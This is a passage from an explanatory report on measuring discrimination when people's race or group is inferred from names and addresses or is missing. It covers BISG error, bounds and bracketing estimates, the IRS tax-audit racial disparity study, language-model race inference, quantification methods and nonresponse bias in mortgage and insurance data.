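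$$\hat\mu_q(a)-\mu(a)=e\,(W-H)-m\,(M-H)$$

Chen and colleagues write the same error as a longer sum. In the example, e and m are both 0.2. The outsiders in area 1 have an approval rate of 70%, compared with 50% for the members found there, which adds 0.2 × 20 = 4 points to the estimate for a. The members missed in area 2 have a rate of 60%, which subtracts 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. The estimate for a is therefore 54% instead of 52%. By the same method, the estimate for b is 2 points too low, so the estimated gap is 22 points instead of 26.

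The error can easily go the other way. Chen and colleagues imagine a lender that approves everybody in a rich area, which is 70% group a, and nobody in an equally large poor area, which is 70% group b. The true gap in approval rates is 40 points. The thresholded estimate is 100 points, because it counts everyone in the rich area as a and everyone in the poor area as b. The weighted estimate is exactly 40, because everyone in the same area gets the same decision.

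Chen and colleagues then tested both estimates on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using only the applicant's census tract as a proxy for race. The thresholded estimate overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and the weighted estimate understated them. The overstatement arose mainly because thresholding identified Black and Hispanic applicants only in areas where their own group predominated, and those applicants had lower approval rates than Black and Hispanic applicants who lived elsewhere.

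A lower cut-off reduced the overstatement, but the paper warns against choosing one for that reason, because the improvement came from two errors that happened to offset each other. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%, so an auditor who chose the higher cut-off out of caution would have discarded most of the data and got a worse estimate.

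Xin and colleagues found both kinds of error in car insurance. They matched North Carolina voters to average monthly premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. Black voters faced premiums $2.66 higher than White voters by self-reported race, and $3.42 higher by inferred race. Labelling errors unrelated to price would have shrunk the gap to $1.71, but the errors were related to place, which affects price, and this more than offset the shrinkage. For Hispanic voters, using inferred labels slightly reduced the gap, from $3.55 to $3.32. These premiums are averages for a standard driver, so two neighbours of the same age and sex always pay the same, which makes errors that follow geography unusually likely to affect the measured gap.

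### What rounding does

Some of the error comes from converting probabilities into single labels, and it would remain even if every probability were correct. Suppose that 100 people each have a 30% chance of being Black and a 70% chance of being White. About 30 of them are Black, but giving each person the most likely label would classify all 100 as White.

Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, found that a commercial voter file used by political campaigns labelled 28.2% fewer voters in North Carolina as Black than had described themselves as Black. Of that shortfall, 16.3 points came from faulty probabilities and 11.9 from rounding each voter's probabilities to a single label. Rounding reduced the count of voters of colour in 48 of the 50 states. Labelling only people whose probability exceeded a high cut-off made the undercount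 worse.

Chasalow and colleagues used BISG to estimate the racial make-up of Florida's voters. Assigning each voter a single race label overstated the White share by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities was more accurate, understating the shares by 1.4 and 0.8 points respectively.

Rounding race probabilities to a single label also affects measured gaps. Chasalow and colleagues show that if names have no bearing on the decision once race and area are known, using these labels always shrinks the measured gap within an area. For example, a 20-point gap is measured as 14 points if 10% of the people labelled a and 20% of those labelled b are in the wrong group. This is consistent with the mortgage data, where the exaggerated gaps came from differences between areas.

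Dong and colleagues recommend using the probabilities directly where possible. For tasks that need a label, they suggest choosing all the labels together so that the totals match the probabilities. In the example of 100 people, about 30 would be labelled Black. This method corrected the totals with almost no loss of accuracy for individuals, but it can't determine which 30 people are Black, so it doesn't remove the bias in a measured gap between groups.

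### Advertising audits

Auditors of advertising platforms usually cannot use race probabilities, because the platforms report only totals. To test whether a platform favours White users, an auditor uploads a list of people, half Black and half White, and runs a job ad and a neutral ad to it at the same time. If the platform shows the job ad to proportionately fewer Black people, its algorithm is probably responsible, since both ads faced the same market. Voter files in most states do not record race, so the auditor has to infer it to build the list.

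Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, studied how errors in inferred race affect an audit's result. In a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters, 47% of the people whom BISG labelled Black at a probability cut-off of 0.5 were White. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 reduced the figure to 38% but left fewer people to use in the audit. Xin and colleagues, who added first names, found that 22% of those labelled Black in the same state were White.

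A list built with inferred labels can hide most of a platform's bias. Suppose a platform shows a job ad to Black users at 0.8 times the normal rate and to everybody else at 1.2 times. With true labels, Black people make up 40% of the job ad's audience and 50% of the neutral ad's, a difference of 10 points. With the error rates in the North Carolina sample, the auditor would see a difference of only 3.3 points. Under the model in the paper, inferred labels always make bias look smaller and never create the appearance of bias where there is none.

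Errors in inferred race affect small audits most. In simulations with a list of 10,000 people, an auditor using inferred labels found no significant bias when the platform showed the ad to Black users at 0.74 to 0.92 times the normal rate, though true labels would have revealed it. The paper's correction uses error rates from people whose race is known to estimate how many Black and White people are in the platform's totals. It detected the bias that the uncorrected test missed, but the evidence comes only from simulated ads and assumes exact knowledge of the error rates, which no real audit has.

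After its 2022 settlement, Meta built a system that uses BISG to even out the delivery of housing, job and credit ads. Imana and colleagues could not tell from Meta's publications whether the system accounts for BISG's errors.

### Language models

Language models are trained on text that mentions people's full names alongside their backgrounds, so they may contain more information about names than a census table does. Dasanaike gave 35 models each voter's full name and county and asked for one racial category. On the samples of 10,000 voters, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash was the most accurate, correctly classifying 83.8% in Florida and 83.5% in North Carolina, compared with about 78% for BISG with first and middle names. It identified 82% of Black voters in Florida and 80% in North Carolina, about 15 percentage points more than BISG.

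Gemini correctly identified 84% of White voters in North Carolina, compared with 93% for BISG. This gap matters little in a sample with equal groups, but two thirds of the state's voters are White. Applying the same rates to the mix of voters in Xin and colleagues' data gives about 83% correct for Gemini and 85% for BISG. The better choice depends on whether the auditor cares more about total mistakes or about finding minority members.

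Few other models did as well. On smaller samples from four states, 30 of the 35 models beat surname-only BISG in every state, but at their lowest reasoning settings only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat BISG with first and middle names in all four. Letting a model reason for longer sometimes made it much less accurate. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini classified 73% of voters correctly without reasoning but 33% with a lot of reasoning, because it then labelled 91% of them White.

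The models kept their advantage in Alabama and South Carolina, which never post their voter files publicly, and with voters who had registered after the models' training data ended. This suggests that the advantage did not come from memorising the files.

An auditor needs probabilities as well as labels, and language models are weaker at estimating probabilities. Gemini doesn't provide any. The probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o differed from the actual frequencies by 0.16 on average in Florida, compared with 0.10 for BISG. Dasanaike reduced the error to 0.03 by training a small classifier on labels from a language model.

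Language models' errors follow neighbourhood income less closely than BISG's do, at least for Black voters, for whom the link was nearly half as strong in three of the four states. There was no improvement for Hispanic voters, because those with names that sound White tend to live in wealthier places. The models' labels also gave more accurate estimates than BISG of racial gaps in voter turnout and in living in a higher-income area. For party registration, a statistical correction applied to BISG's probabilities worked better than the models' labels.

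More accurate labels did not produce reliable uncertainty ranges. Dasanaike computed ranges for 18 racial gaps by repeatedly drawing each voter's race from the classifier's probabilities. Only 5 of the ranges contained the true gap, and none of the 6 for party registration did. The ranges accounted for chance in the draws but not for systematic errors in the labels, so an auditor who relied on them would usually be confident in a range that excluded the true gap.

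## What can be concluded when group membership is only probable?

An auditor who works from surnames and addresses has two tables. The lender's table lists each applicant's proxy value and decision, and the census table gives the share of each group at each proxy value. Neither table links a person's group to a decision. In the two-area example, the auditor knows that 80 of the 100 applicants in area 1 belong to group a and that the lender approved 54 of the 100, but not how many of those 54 belong to a. Better probabilities would not help, because the 80% is already exact, and neither would a million more applicants from the same two areas.

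In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved that this limit is general. Two such tables determine the approval gap only if, in practically every cell, everyone belongs to the same group or everyone gets the same decision. Otherwise more than one gap fits the data, and choosing among them requires an assumption. The weighted estimate, for instance, assumes that neighbours from different groups have the same chance of approval. Kallus and colleagues recommend reporting bounds instead, meaning the smallest and largest gaps consistent with the data.

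### The smallest and largest possible gap

Let p be the share of a cell's people who belong to group a, and q the share whom the lender approved. The share s who belong to a and got approval must satisfy

$$\max(0,\;p+q-1)\;\le\; s\;\le\;\min(p,q)$$

The overlap between two sets cannot be larger than the smaller set, which gives the upper limit. If the two shares add up to more than 1, the sets must overlap by at least the excess, which gives the lower limit. In area 1, the 80 members of a and the 54 approved applicants add up to 134 among 100 people, so at least 34 members of a were approved.

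| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Both areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of a | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Approved applicants | 54 | 76 | 130 |
| Fewest members of a among the approved | 34 | 0 | 34 |
| Most members of a among the approved | 54 | 20 | 74 |

The lender therefore approved between 34% and 74% of group a. The remaining 56 to 96 approvals went to the 100 members of b. The gap in favour of b lies anywhere from 56 − 74 = −18 points to 96 − 34 = +62 points. This range includes the true gap of 26 points, but also zero and gaps in favour of a. No value in the range can be ruled out, because each one matches some possible pattern of approvals. Knowing the applicants' areas still narrows the range. An auditor who knew only that the lender approved 130 of the 200 applicants and that half of the applicants belonged to a would get a range from −70 to +70 points.

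The width of the range follows from the same inequality:

$$\frac{E[\min(p,\,1-p,\,q,\,1-q)]}{\Pr(A=a)\,\Pr(A=b)}$$

The range here is 0.2 / 0.25, or 80 percentage points, wide. It is narrow if the proxy nearly determines group membership, or if nearly everybody in a cell gets the same decision. It is widest for a credit model that approves 50% of applicants in every neighbourhood.

The true-positive gap also has bounds if the lender's table includes outcomes. A group's true-positive rate is lowest when the group contains as few approved repayers and as many refused repayers as the inequality allows.

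Kallus and colleagues tested the bounds on 14,903 US mortgage applications. Applicants had reported their race, so the true gap was known. The proxies were the applicant's county, income, or both. The public data leave out surnames, so this was not a test of BISG. Every range contained the true gap, but all were wide and included zero.

The researchers got clearer results with warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between patients. They built an algorithm that recommends a high or a low dose and tested it on White, Black and Asian patients whose doctors had already found the correct dose. Certain gene variants predict both the dose and the patient's race, which makes them an unusually strong proxy. The bounds computed with these variants showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm recommended it less often to Asian patients than to others. The researchers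 could not determine the direction of the gap between Black and White patients, even after adding current medications to the proxy.

Kallus and colleagues argue that a wide range may still be useful as a warning against trusting a single estimate. But a regulator would struggle to act on a range from −18 to +62, so there is a strong incentive to add assumptions. One assumption they tried was smoothness, meaning that the racial mix among approved applicants changes only gradually as income rises. With income as the only proxy, this narrowed the range enough to suggest that the approval rate for White applicants was higher than for Black applicants or about the same. However, they had set the smoothness to the strictest level that the data did not contradict, and the two tables don't show whether the racial mix really changes that gradually.

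### Two estimates on either side of the truth

A regression estimate uses the slope of the decision on the probability of group membership to measure the gap. In the example, the approval rate is 76% where the probability of belonging to group a is 0.2 and 54% where it is 0.8. The rate falls by 22 points as the probability rises by 0.6, which gives an estimated gap of 22 / 0.6 = 36.7 points over the full range from 0 to 1. The true gap of 26 points lies between this estimate and the weighted estimate of 13.2 points for the same data.

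Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, proved when this happens. Write D for the decision, I for membership in a, p for its probability and δ for a's approval rate minus b's. In large samples the two estimates are

$$\hat\delta_W=\delta-\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(D,I\mid p)]}{\mathrm{Var}(I)},\qquad \hat\delta_R=\delta+\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(D,p\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}$$

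The first covariance is negative in the example (−0.032 in both areas), because the lender approved members of group a less often than their neighbours. The second compares people of the same group who have different proxy values. In each group, the approval rate was 10 percentage points lower in area 1 than in area 2, so this covariance is also negative (−0.0096). The covariances enter the two error formulas with opposite signs, so if they have the same sign, one estimate is too high, the other is too low, and the true value lies between them.

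An auditor can also add the two assumptions one at a time. If the auditor assumes only that the lender treats members of a no better than their neighbours, on average, the lower end of the range rises from −18 to 13.2 points. If the auditor also assumes that, within each group, the lender approves people in mostly-a areas no more often than people elsewhere, the upper end falls from 62 to 36.7 points.

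If the signs differ, the true gap lies outside the range between the two estimates. Suppose that the lender approves 60% of a and 80% of b in area 1, and 50% of a and 70% of b in area 2. Within each area, a still has the lower approval rate, but both groups now do better in area 1. The true gap is 14 points in favour of b, while the weighted estimate is 1.2 points and the regression estimate is 3.3. An auditor who assumed that the true gap lay between the estimates would therefore report a gap of at most about 3 points.

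When the probabilities are accurate, the two estimates always have the same sign, because the weighted estimate equals the regression estimate multiplied by Var(p)/Var(I), a number between 0 and 1 (0.36 in this example). The range between them therefore includes zero only if both estimates are zero, so their matching signs are not evidence that a gap exists. Whether the true gap lies within that range depends on the signs of the covariances.

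The auditor cannot determine those signs from the two tables, but can do so with a small sample of people whose groups are known. The auditor sorts the sample by proxy probability and checks whether members of a fare worse than members of b who have the same probability, and whether decisions within each group become less favourable as the probability rises. The gap measured in the sample might well differ in size from the gap elsewhere, because the sample is often not representative. It may come from one state, or contain only people who vote. The signs are more likely to hold elsewhere, though relying on them is still an assumption, weaker than assuming that the gap is the same size.

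### Race and tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, does not record taxpayers' race. Elzayn and colleagues, who included economists at the IRS and the Treasury, studied whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. They had about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000 (0.53%). They estimated the probability that each main filer was Black with the version of BISG that also uses first names, using census areas of 600 to 3,000 people.

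The researchers matched taxpayers to North Carolina's voter file to get a labelled sample of about 2.5 million people. In this sample, the IRS had audited Black taxpayers more often than others with the same predicted probability of being Black. Within each race, the audit rate also rose with the predicted probability. Both covariances were therefore positive, and both were statistically significant. They stayed positive when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the whole country, and voter files from six other states gave similar results.

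The weighted estimate is that the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The regression estimate of the gap is 1.34 points. These estimates are the lower and upper limits on the gap, and they imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. With so many returns, sampling error was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the weighted estimate was only 0.81 to 0.82 points. Almost all the uncertainty came from not knowing which people with similar names and addresses were Black.

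The bounds of Kallus and colleagues were too wide to show which group the IRS audited more. Tax audits are so rare that, in most neighbourhoods, Black residents could have received all of them or none. The narrower range therefore depends on the assumption about signs, which the matched sample supports for taxpayers as a whole.

The bracket does not hold for every subgroup. Among taxpayers who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers, the two estimates were 0.10 and 0.18 points. In the North Carolina sample, the true gap for this group was slightly larger than the regression estimate, so it fell outside the bracket. The second covariance also had the wrong sign for married couples who claimed the credit on a joint return. An auditor who breaks a result down by subgroup has to test the covariance signs again in each one.

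### Why the gap arose

Most of the racial gap in audit rates came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). The IRS audited 1.45% of them, against 0.31% of other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. But even among claimants, the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. A computer selects most of these returns for audit without using race as an input.

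To find the cause, the researchers needed an outcome label, the amount of tax each person had really failed to pay, and ordinary audits supply it only for the people the IRS chose to audit. They used 71,878 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the agency had selected at random and checked almost line by line. With these they could simulate other ways of choosing 1.45% of claimants:

| How the returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
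|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaim of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total of unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual total of unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

An audit rule selects different taxpayers depending on the kind of error it looks for. The IRS's main program for EITC returns looks for credits that people should not have received. Eligibility often depends on whether a child lives with the taxpayer, and Black claimants made mistakes about this more often (by the weighted estimate, 27% of them claimed an ineligible dependant, against 16% of others). The largest sums of unpaid tax mostly came from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black. A rule that ranked returns by all unpaid tax would have reversed the gap in selection rates.

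The choice of target did not explain the whole gap. If the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed, the gap would still have been 1.08 points, compared with the 1.96 that the weighted estimate gave for claimants. Faulty predictions may account for some of the difference. For example, the birth records that the agency uses to check claims more often lacked the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

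The IRS had a practical reason to focus on credits. It checks most of these claims by mail, at about $23 a return, while auditing a return with substantial business income costs about $370. Changing the target while keeping the same number of audits would raise costs nearly tenfold. Elzayn and colleagues calculated that the extra unpaid tax uncovered would far exceed the extra cost, but they expected that the agency would have to audit fewer claimants in the short run.

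### What the IRS did

In a September 2023 letter to the Senate, the IRS (2023) wrote that its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised to substantially reduce the number of postal audits aimed at the EITC and similar credits. It had already changed how its risk score used information about where children live and was starting to pilot two other selection methods, but it did not say whether either would rank returns by total unpaid tax. Werfel (2023), the commissioner at the time, added in *Prepared Remarks* that the agency had used the race probabilities only to analyse past audits and would not use them to choose whom to audit.

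The IRS did audit fewer EITC claims in the 2024 fiscal year, but whether the racial gap narrowed is less clear. TIGTA (2025), the inspector general that oversees the agency, reported that the IRS had no results from its changes yet and had not set goals for measuring success. In a letter published by the Treasury Department (2024), however, its advisers on fair tax administration wrote that official reports on improper payments had led Congress and government watchdogs to demand more EITC audits. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Increased High-Income Taxpayer Audits in 2024, TIGTA Says* (2025) reported that the inspector general expected staff cuts would probably stall a shift towards auditing people with high incomes. Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reported that audits still fell overwhelmingly on taxpayers at the two ends of the income scale.

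### The same method for other measures

The approval gap is the easiest case. Elzayn, Black and colleagues extended the bracket to the true-positive gap and several other measures in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*. For the true-positive gap, the auditor calculates both estimates only among people who deserved a favourable decision, and uses a small labelled subset to check the signs of the covariances among them.

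The probabilities must also be accurate for the applicants who would repay. BISG gives the share of an area's residents who belong to a group, which may differ from the share among its reliable borrowers. If 80% of an area's applicants belong to group a but only 70% of those who would repay do, an auditor who uses 80% will get both estimates wrong, whatever the signs. On voter records and on COMPAS, a reoffending dataset common in fairness research, the method's ranges were at best 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods.

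### Combining internal records with outside statistics

Unlike an outsider, a bank that audits its own model can calculate the model's decision for any combination of inputs, but it still doesn't know how those inputs are distributed within each group. The bank in *Beyond Internal Data* has records of savings and occupation and can use a public census table of occupation by ethnicity, but the two sources share only the occupation column. If the model simply approved people with high savings, the calculation would be the same as for the two areas, with occupations in place of areas and high savers in place of approved applicants.

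For other models, *Beyond Internal Data* describes a program that generates thousands of possible joint distributions of savings, occupation and ethnicity consistent with both tables, and calculates the gap under each one. The smallest and largest gaps are the bounds, and the average is the single estimate.

In 25,000 simulated cases, the bounds always contained the true approval gap. The average is less accurate for a single audit than the paper suggests. Its error in individual cases had a standard deviation of about 15 points, as large as many gaps that auditors look for. The paper considers the average reasonably accurate because its errors averaged only 0.2 points across all cases. But the cases were random, so errors in opposite directions cancelled, and even guessing "no gap" every time would probably have scored well.

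The simulations used three yes/no variables, and the computing time grows exponentially as variables are added. A real credit model has dozens of inputs with many values each. The method also depends on the census describing the bank's applicants. If the share of people in each occupation differs between the two tables, the program can keep the census figures and match only the savings within each occupation. But it can't correct for a difference in ethnicity within an occupation. For example, if the nurses who apply to this bank are more often white than nurses in general, the range may be wrong, and neither table would show it.

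### Estimating group shares without classifying anyone

To measure an approval gap, an auditor needs to know each group's share of the people the lender approved and of those it refused, but not which group any individual belongs to. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, estimate these shares with quantification, a branch of machine learning that estimates how common a class is in a set of people without having to decide who belongs to it.

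The thousand loan applicants can illustrate a basic form of this. Suppose that a classifier labels 80% of group A correctly and mistakes 30% of group B for A. The lender approved 390 people from A and 180 from B, so the classifier labels 0.8 × 390 + 0.3 × 180 = 366 of the 570 approved applicants as A. By the same sum, it labels 234 of the 430 refused applicants as A. Taking those labels at face value gives approval rates of 61% for A and 51% for B, a gap of 10 points instead of the true 20. But an auditor who knows the error rates can work backwards. If n people include x members of A, the number with the label A should be 0.8x + 0.3(n − x), so

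$$x=\frac{\text{number labelled A}-0.3\,n}{0.8-0.3}$$

This gives the true numbers, 390 among the approved and 210 among the refused, and the gap is again 20 points. The auditor still does not know which of the approved people make up the 390.

The auditor learns the error rates from a modest set of people whose group is known. Fabris and colleagues split this set by the model's decision and train one estimator for approved people and another for refused people. They compared six quantification methods under five kinds of difficulty, such as a labelled set whose make-up differs from that of the live data. They report more accurate approval gaps than the thresholded and weighted estimates gave, and note that those two estimates come from the same family of methods. Two of their methods measured the gap precisely but were poor at guessing individuals' groups, which is an advantage if someone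 might misuse the estimator to find out people's ethnicity.

The separate estimators matter because the errors may depend on the decision, as they do when BISG mislabels Black people in affluent areas. Suppose the classifier finds 80% of the refused members of A but only 70% of the approved ones. An auditor who used 80% for both would calculate a gap of about 6 points instead of 20. The auditor could detect the difference with labels from both approved and refused applicants, but not with labels only from approved customers, the people a lender knows best.

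### Whether weak proxies are enough

A classifier that often guesses group membership wrong can in principle still give the exact gap between groups, as long as its error rates are known. In *Weak Proxies Are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2023), Zhu and colleagues argue that an auditor can learn those error rates without any true labels, by using three proxies that guess the same attribute. They prefer weak proxies to strong ones because weak proxies reveal less about each person. Their example on the COMPAS data used proxies that were right only about 69% of the time.

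The error rates of three imperfect proxies for group membership can be calculated from their guesses alone. With two groups, each proxy has two unknown error rates, one per group, and the groups' shares of the population are determined by one more unknown, which makes seven. Three yes/no guesses can combine in eight ways, and the frequencies of these patterns add up to 1, which leaves seven independent equations. Two proxies would give five unknowns and only three equations. The solution is unique if each proxy does better than chance and if, within each group, the proxies' errors are independent.

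A weaker proxy gives less precise estimates. The correction divides by the difference between the rates at which the proxy assigns the label A in the two groups, which was 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 in the example. If a proxy is right 69% of the time in both groups, the difference is 0.38, so the correction multiplies random errors in the counts by 2.6. If it is right only 55% of the time, the errors grow tenfold, and an audit of a few thousand people would find very little.

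Proxies with unrelated errors are also hard to find. The proxies for race available to lenders mostly rely on the same surname and address, so if one proxy is wrong about a person, the others will probably be wrong too. In the equations, this agreement would then count as a sign of accuracy, and the auditor would correct too little. Checking for this requires data on people whose true group is known, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

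## What happens when only some people state their group?

An organisation can ask people to state their group instead of guessing it from their names and addresses. Their answers are usually better than guesses, but some people will leave the question blank. Deleting those people's records is the easiest way to handle the blanks, but it can reverse the result of an audit.

Suppose a lender receives 400 applications from group a and 600 from group b. It approves 50% of a and 60% of b, so the true approval gap is 10 percentage points in favour of b. In b, 80% of applicants state their group, whether approved or rejected. In a, 80% of approved applicants state theirs, but only 40% of rejected applicants do.

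| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 600 |
| Approved | 200 (50%) | 360 (60%) |
| Approved, and stated their group | 160 | 288 |
| Rejected, and stated their group | 80 | 192 |
| Approval rate among those who answered | 160 of 240 (66.7%) | 288 of 480 (60%) |

An auditor who leaves out applicants who didn't state their group finds a gap of 6.7 points in favour of group a. The overall response rate would do little to alert the auditor to a problem, because 72% of applicants answered, which is enough to pass the 70% rule that the Department for Work and Pensions applies to its equality questions.

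The size of the distortion depends on two response rates within each group. Write r₁ for the share of approved people who answer and r₀ for the share of rejected people who do. Then

$$\frac{\text{approvals}}{\text{rejections}}\ \text{among those who answer}=\frac{\text{approvals}}{\text{rejections}}\ \text{in the whole group}\times\frac{r_1}{r_0}$$

The lender approves half of group a, but 80% of those approved state their group and only 40% of those rejected do. The auditor therefore sees two approvals for every rejection in a, an approval rate of 66.7%. In b, approved and rejected people respond at the same rate, so the measured approval rate matches the true one. A low response rate doesn't distort the approval gap if, within each group, it is equally low for approved and rejected people. If only 40% of a answered, regardless of the decision, the auditor would still measure an approval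 rate of 50%.

### Three reasons for a blank

Statisticians classify missing data by cause, using terms that go back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Data are *missing completely at random* if everybody's answer is equally likely to be missing, for instance because the lender shows the question to a randomly chosen half of its applicants. Dropping the records with blanks then makes estimates less precise but does not favour either group. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) tested a method for training fairer models on a census dataset after 90% of the gender labels had been deleted at random. With about 3,000 labels left, the method did only slightly worse than with all of them. This is a mild test, because people don't decide at random whether to answer.

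Despite the name, data are *missing at random* when the chance of a blank varies, but only with facts that the auditor has for everyone. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (2017) gives the formal definition. Suppose that online applicants skip the question more often than people who apply in a branch, and that nothing else affects who skips it. An auditor who knows how each person applied can correct for this.

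Data are *missing not at random* if the chance that a label is missing depends on the label itself, or on something unrecorded, even after the auditor accounts for all the recorded data. The lender's data are missing not at random because a rejected member of group a is half as likely to state their group as a rejected member of group b. People may withhold their group, for example, if they expect a lender to use it against them.

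An auditor can often rule out pure chance as the explanation for who answers. The lender knows whom it approved, and can see that 80% of approved applicants answered but only 62% of rejected ones did. It can't check whether, among rejected applicants, members of group a answered as often as members of group b, because it doesn't know the groups of those who didn't answer.

### How many people answer

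Response rates vary widely. KFF, a US health policy organisation, reports in *Marketplace Plan Selections by Race/Ethnicity* that race was unknown for 50.0% of people who bought insurance through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2024 and 50.5% in 2025, even with people known to be Hispanic counted separately. In 2026 the share ranged from 8% in Kentucky to 82% in Colorado, up from 43% in Colorado in 2024. Attitudes to privacy surely did not change that much in two years, so much of the variation probably comes from how each marketplace asks for and records the answer.

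The design of the form also mattered in the US government's pandemic loans to small businesses, where the application left out the lending agency's standard questions on race and gender. *Did disadvantaged individuals benefit from paycheck protection loans*, a page from a federal oversight website, reports that 76% of borrowers did not state their race and 61% did not state their gender. The Center for Public Integrity's *Paycheck Protection Program application forms* found that small lenders reported race or ethnicity more often than large ones such as JPMorgan Chase.

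Employers tend to get more answers from their own staff, but response rates still vary by topic. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD Civil Servant Diversity Statistics* (2026) reports a declaration rate of 63.4% for disability, against more than 70% for religion and for sexual orientation. Among British defence staff aged 16 to 29, the rate for each of the three was below 60%, so the ministry did not publish their figures.

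Response rates can also improve. Across the UK civil service, the share of staff who declare their sexual orientation rose from 38.1% in 2015 to 74.4% in 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Civil Service Statistics 2026* (2026). Over the same period, the proportion identifying as lesbian, gay, bisexual or another orientation doubled from 3.7% to 7.4%. Those staff may once have been more likely than others to leave the question blank, the civil service may have recruited more of them, or more people may have come to describe themselves this way. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would mean that the early figures were biased.

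### Blanks in mortgage records

Mortgages provide the best evidence that missing group labels can be related to decisions, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires US lenders to report applications whether or not the applicant stated a race. *Missing Race Data in HMDA* (Dietrich, 2001) reports that, in the 1997 data, 62% of applications to refinance a conventional mortgage led to a loan when race was recorded, against 24% when it was not. The rate for all these applications was about 50%, so an analyst who deleted those without race would have overstated it by 12 points. For home purchases the rates were closer, at 54% with race recorded and 45% without.

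By 1999, race was missing from 38.8% of conventional refinance applications, up from 12.0% in 1993. The missing answers had several causes besides refusal. Some people applied by post or telephone, some brokers did not pass the information on, and Dietrich also counted the answer "other" as missing.

Whether dropping these records distorts the gap between groups depends on who left the question blank. Dietrich found that counties with larger Black and Hispanic populations had more blanks, and concluded that simple comparisons of denial rates might understate racial gaps, while the statistical models examiners used at a later stage might overstate them. But county averages reveal little about which residents left the question blank, and the analysis did not control for creditworthiness. An earlier study by Paul Huck found that blanks were spread fairly evenly across racial groups.

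The National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), a US non-profit, agrees with Huck and reports that nearly a quarter of mortgage records lack demographic data. *Banks are omitting data about race from home loans* (del Castillo, 2024) partly explains why. More than 12% of borrowers do not state their race, and companies that buy loans from other lenders need not keep the information. Analysts used to assume that people who left the question blank were mostly white. The NCRC now argues that they are about as diverse as everybody else, and it excludes them when it calculates each group's share of loans.

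That reasoning can justify calculating shares without justifying calculating approval gaps. Suppose that in both of the lender's groups, 80% of approved applicants and 40% of rejected ones answered. The approval rates among those who answered would be 66.7% for group a and 75% for group b, a gap of 8.3 points instead of the true 10, even though applicants who received the same decision were equally likely to answer in both groups.

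Even when many group labels are missing, the resulting bias may be small. *Race and Ethnicity and Prehospital Use of Opioid or Ketamine Analgesia* studied pain relief given by US ambulance crews, whose records lacked the patient's race in 4% of cases in one region and 49% in another. In its main comparison, filling in the missing races gave results similar to leaving those patients out.

### Reweighting

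Instead of deleting the blanks, an auditor can give more weight to respondents from the kinds of people who seldom answer. If 40% of rejected applicants answered, each of them counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 people. This method, called inverse probability weighting, dates from 1952. In the case where 80% of approved applicants and 40% of rejected applicants answered in both groups, a's 160 approvals count as 200 and its 80 rejections also count as 200, which gives the correct approval rate of 50%. The method corrects b's rate in the same way.

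The method assumes that the labels are missing at random, so it fails on the original example. There, 448 of the 560 approved applicants (80%) and 272 of the 440 rejected ones (61.8%) stated their group. Weighting by these rates turns the 80 recorded rejections in a into an estimated 129, but the true number is 200. The estimated approval rates are 60.7% for a and 53.7% for b, so the gap in favour of a grows slightly, from 6.7 points to 7.0. Adding other facts that predict who answers, such as age or the type of application, would help only if they explained why so few of a's rejected applicants answered.

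### Imputation

Imputation fills in each missing group label with an estimate based on people who did answer. If the auditor uses only the lender's decision to make the estimate, imputation gives the same 7.0-point gap as reweighting, because both rest on the same assumption. Using surnames and addresses can improve the estimate, since they carry information about the people who did not answer.

Branham, Finegold and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Missing Race and Ethnicity Information After Imputation*, filled in missing data for HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, where race or ethnicity was missing for 31.5% of the plans people chose between 2015 and 2021. They first used answers the same people had given in other years, which cut the missing share to 22.2%. For the rest they used a version of BISG that includes first names. Imputation raised the Black share of 2021 enrolment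 from 6.2% to 11.3% and the Hispanic share from 12.5% to 22.6%. Every group's share had to rise, because the earlier figures counted the blanks in the total, but the White share rose proportionately less, from 38.7% to 54.0%. The researchers inferred that Black and Hispanic people were more likely to have left the question blank.

The method assumes that people who don't answer are otherwise similar to people with the same name and neighbourhood who do. It was also poor at identifying American Indian and Alaska Native people, scoring 0.62 for them against 0.94 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

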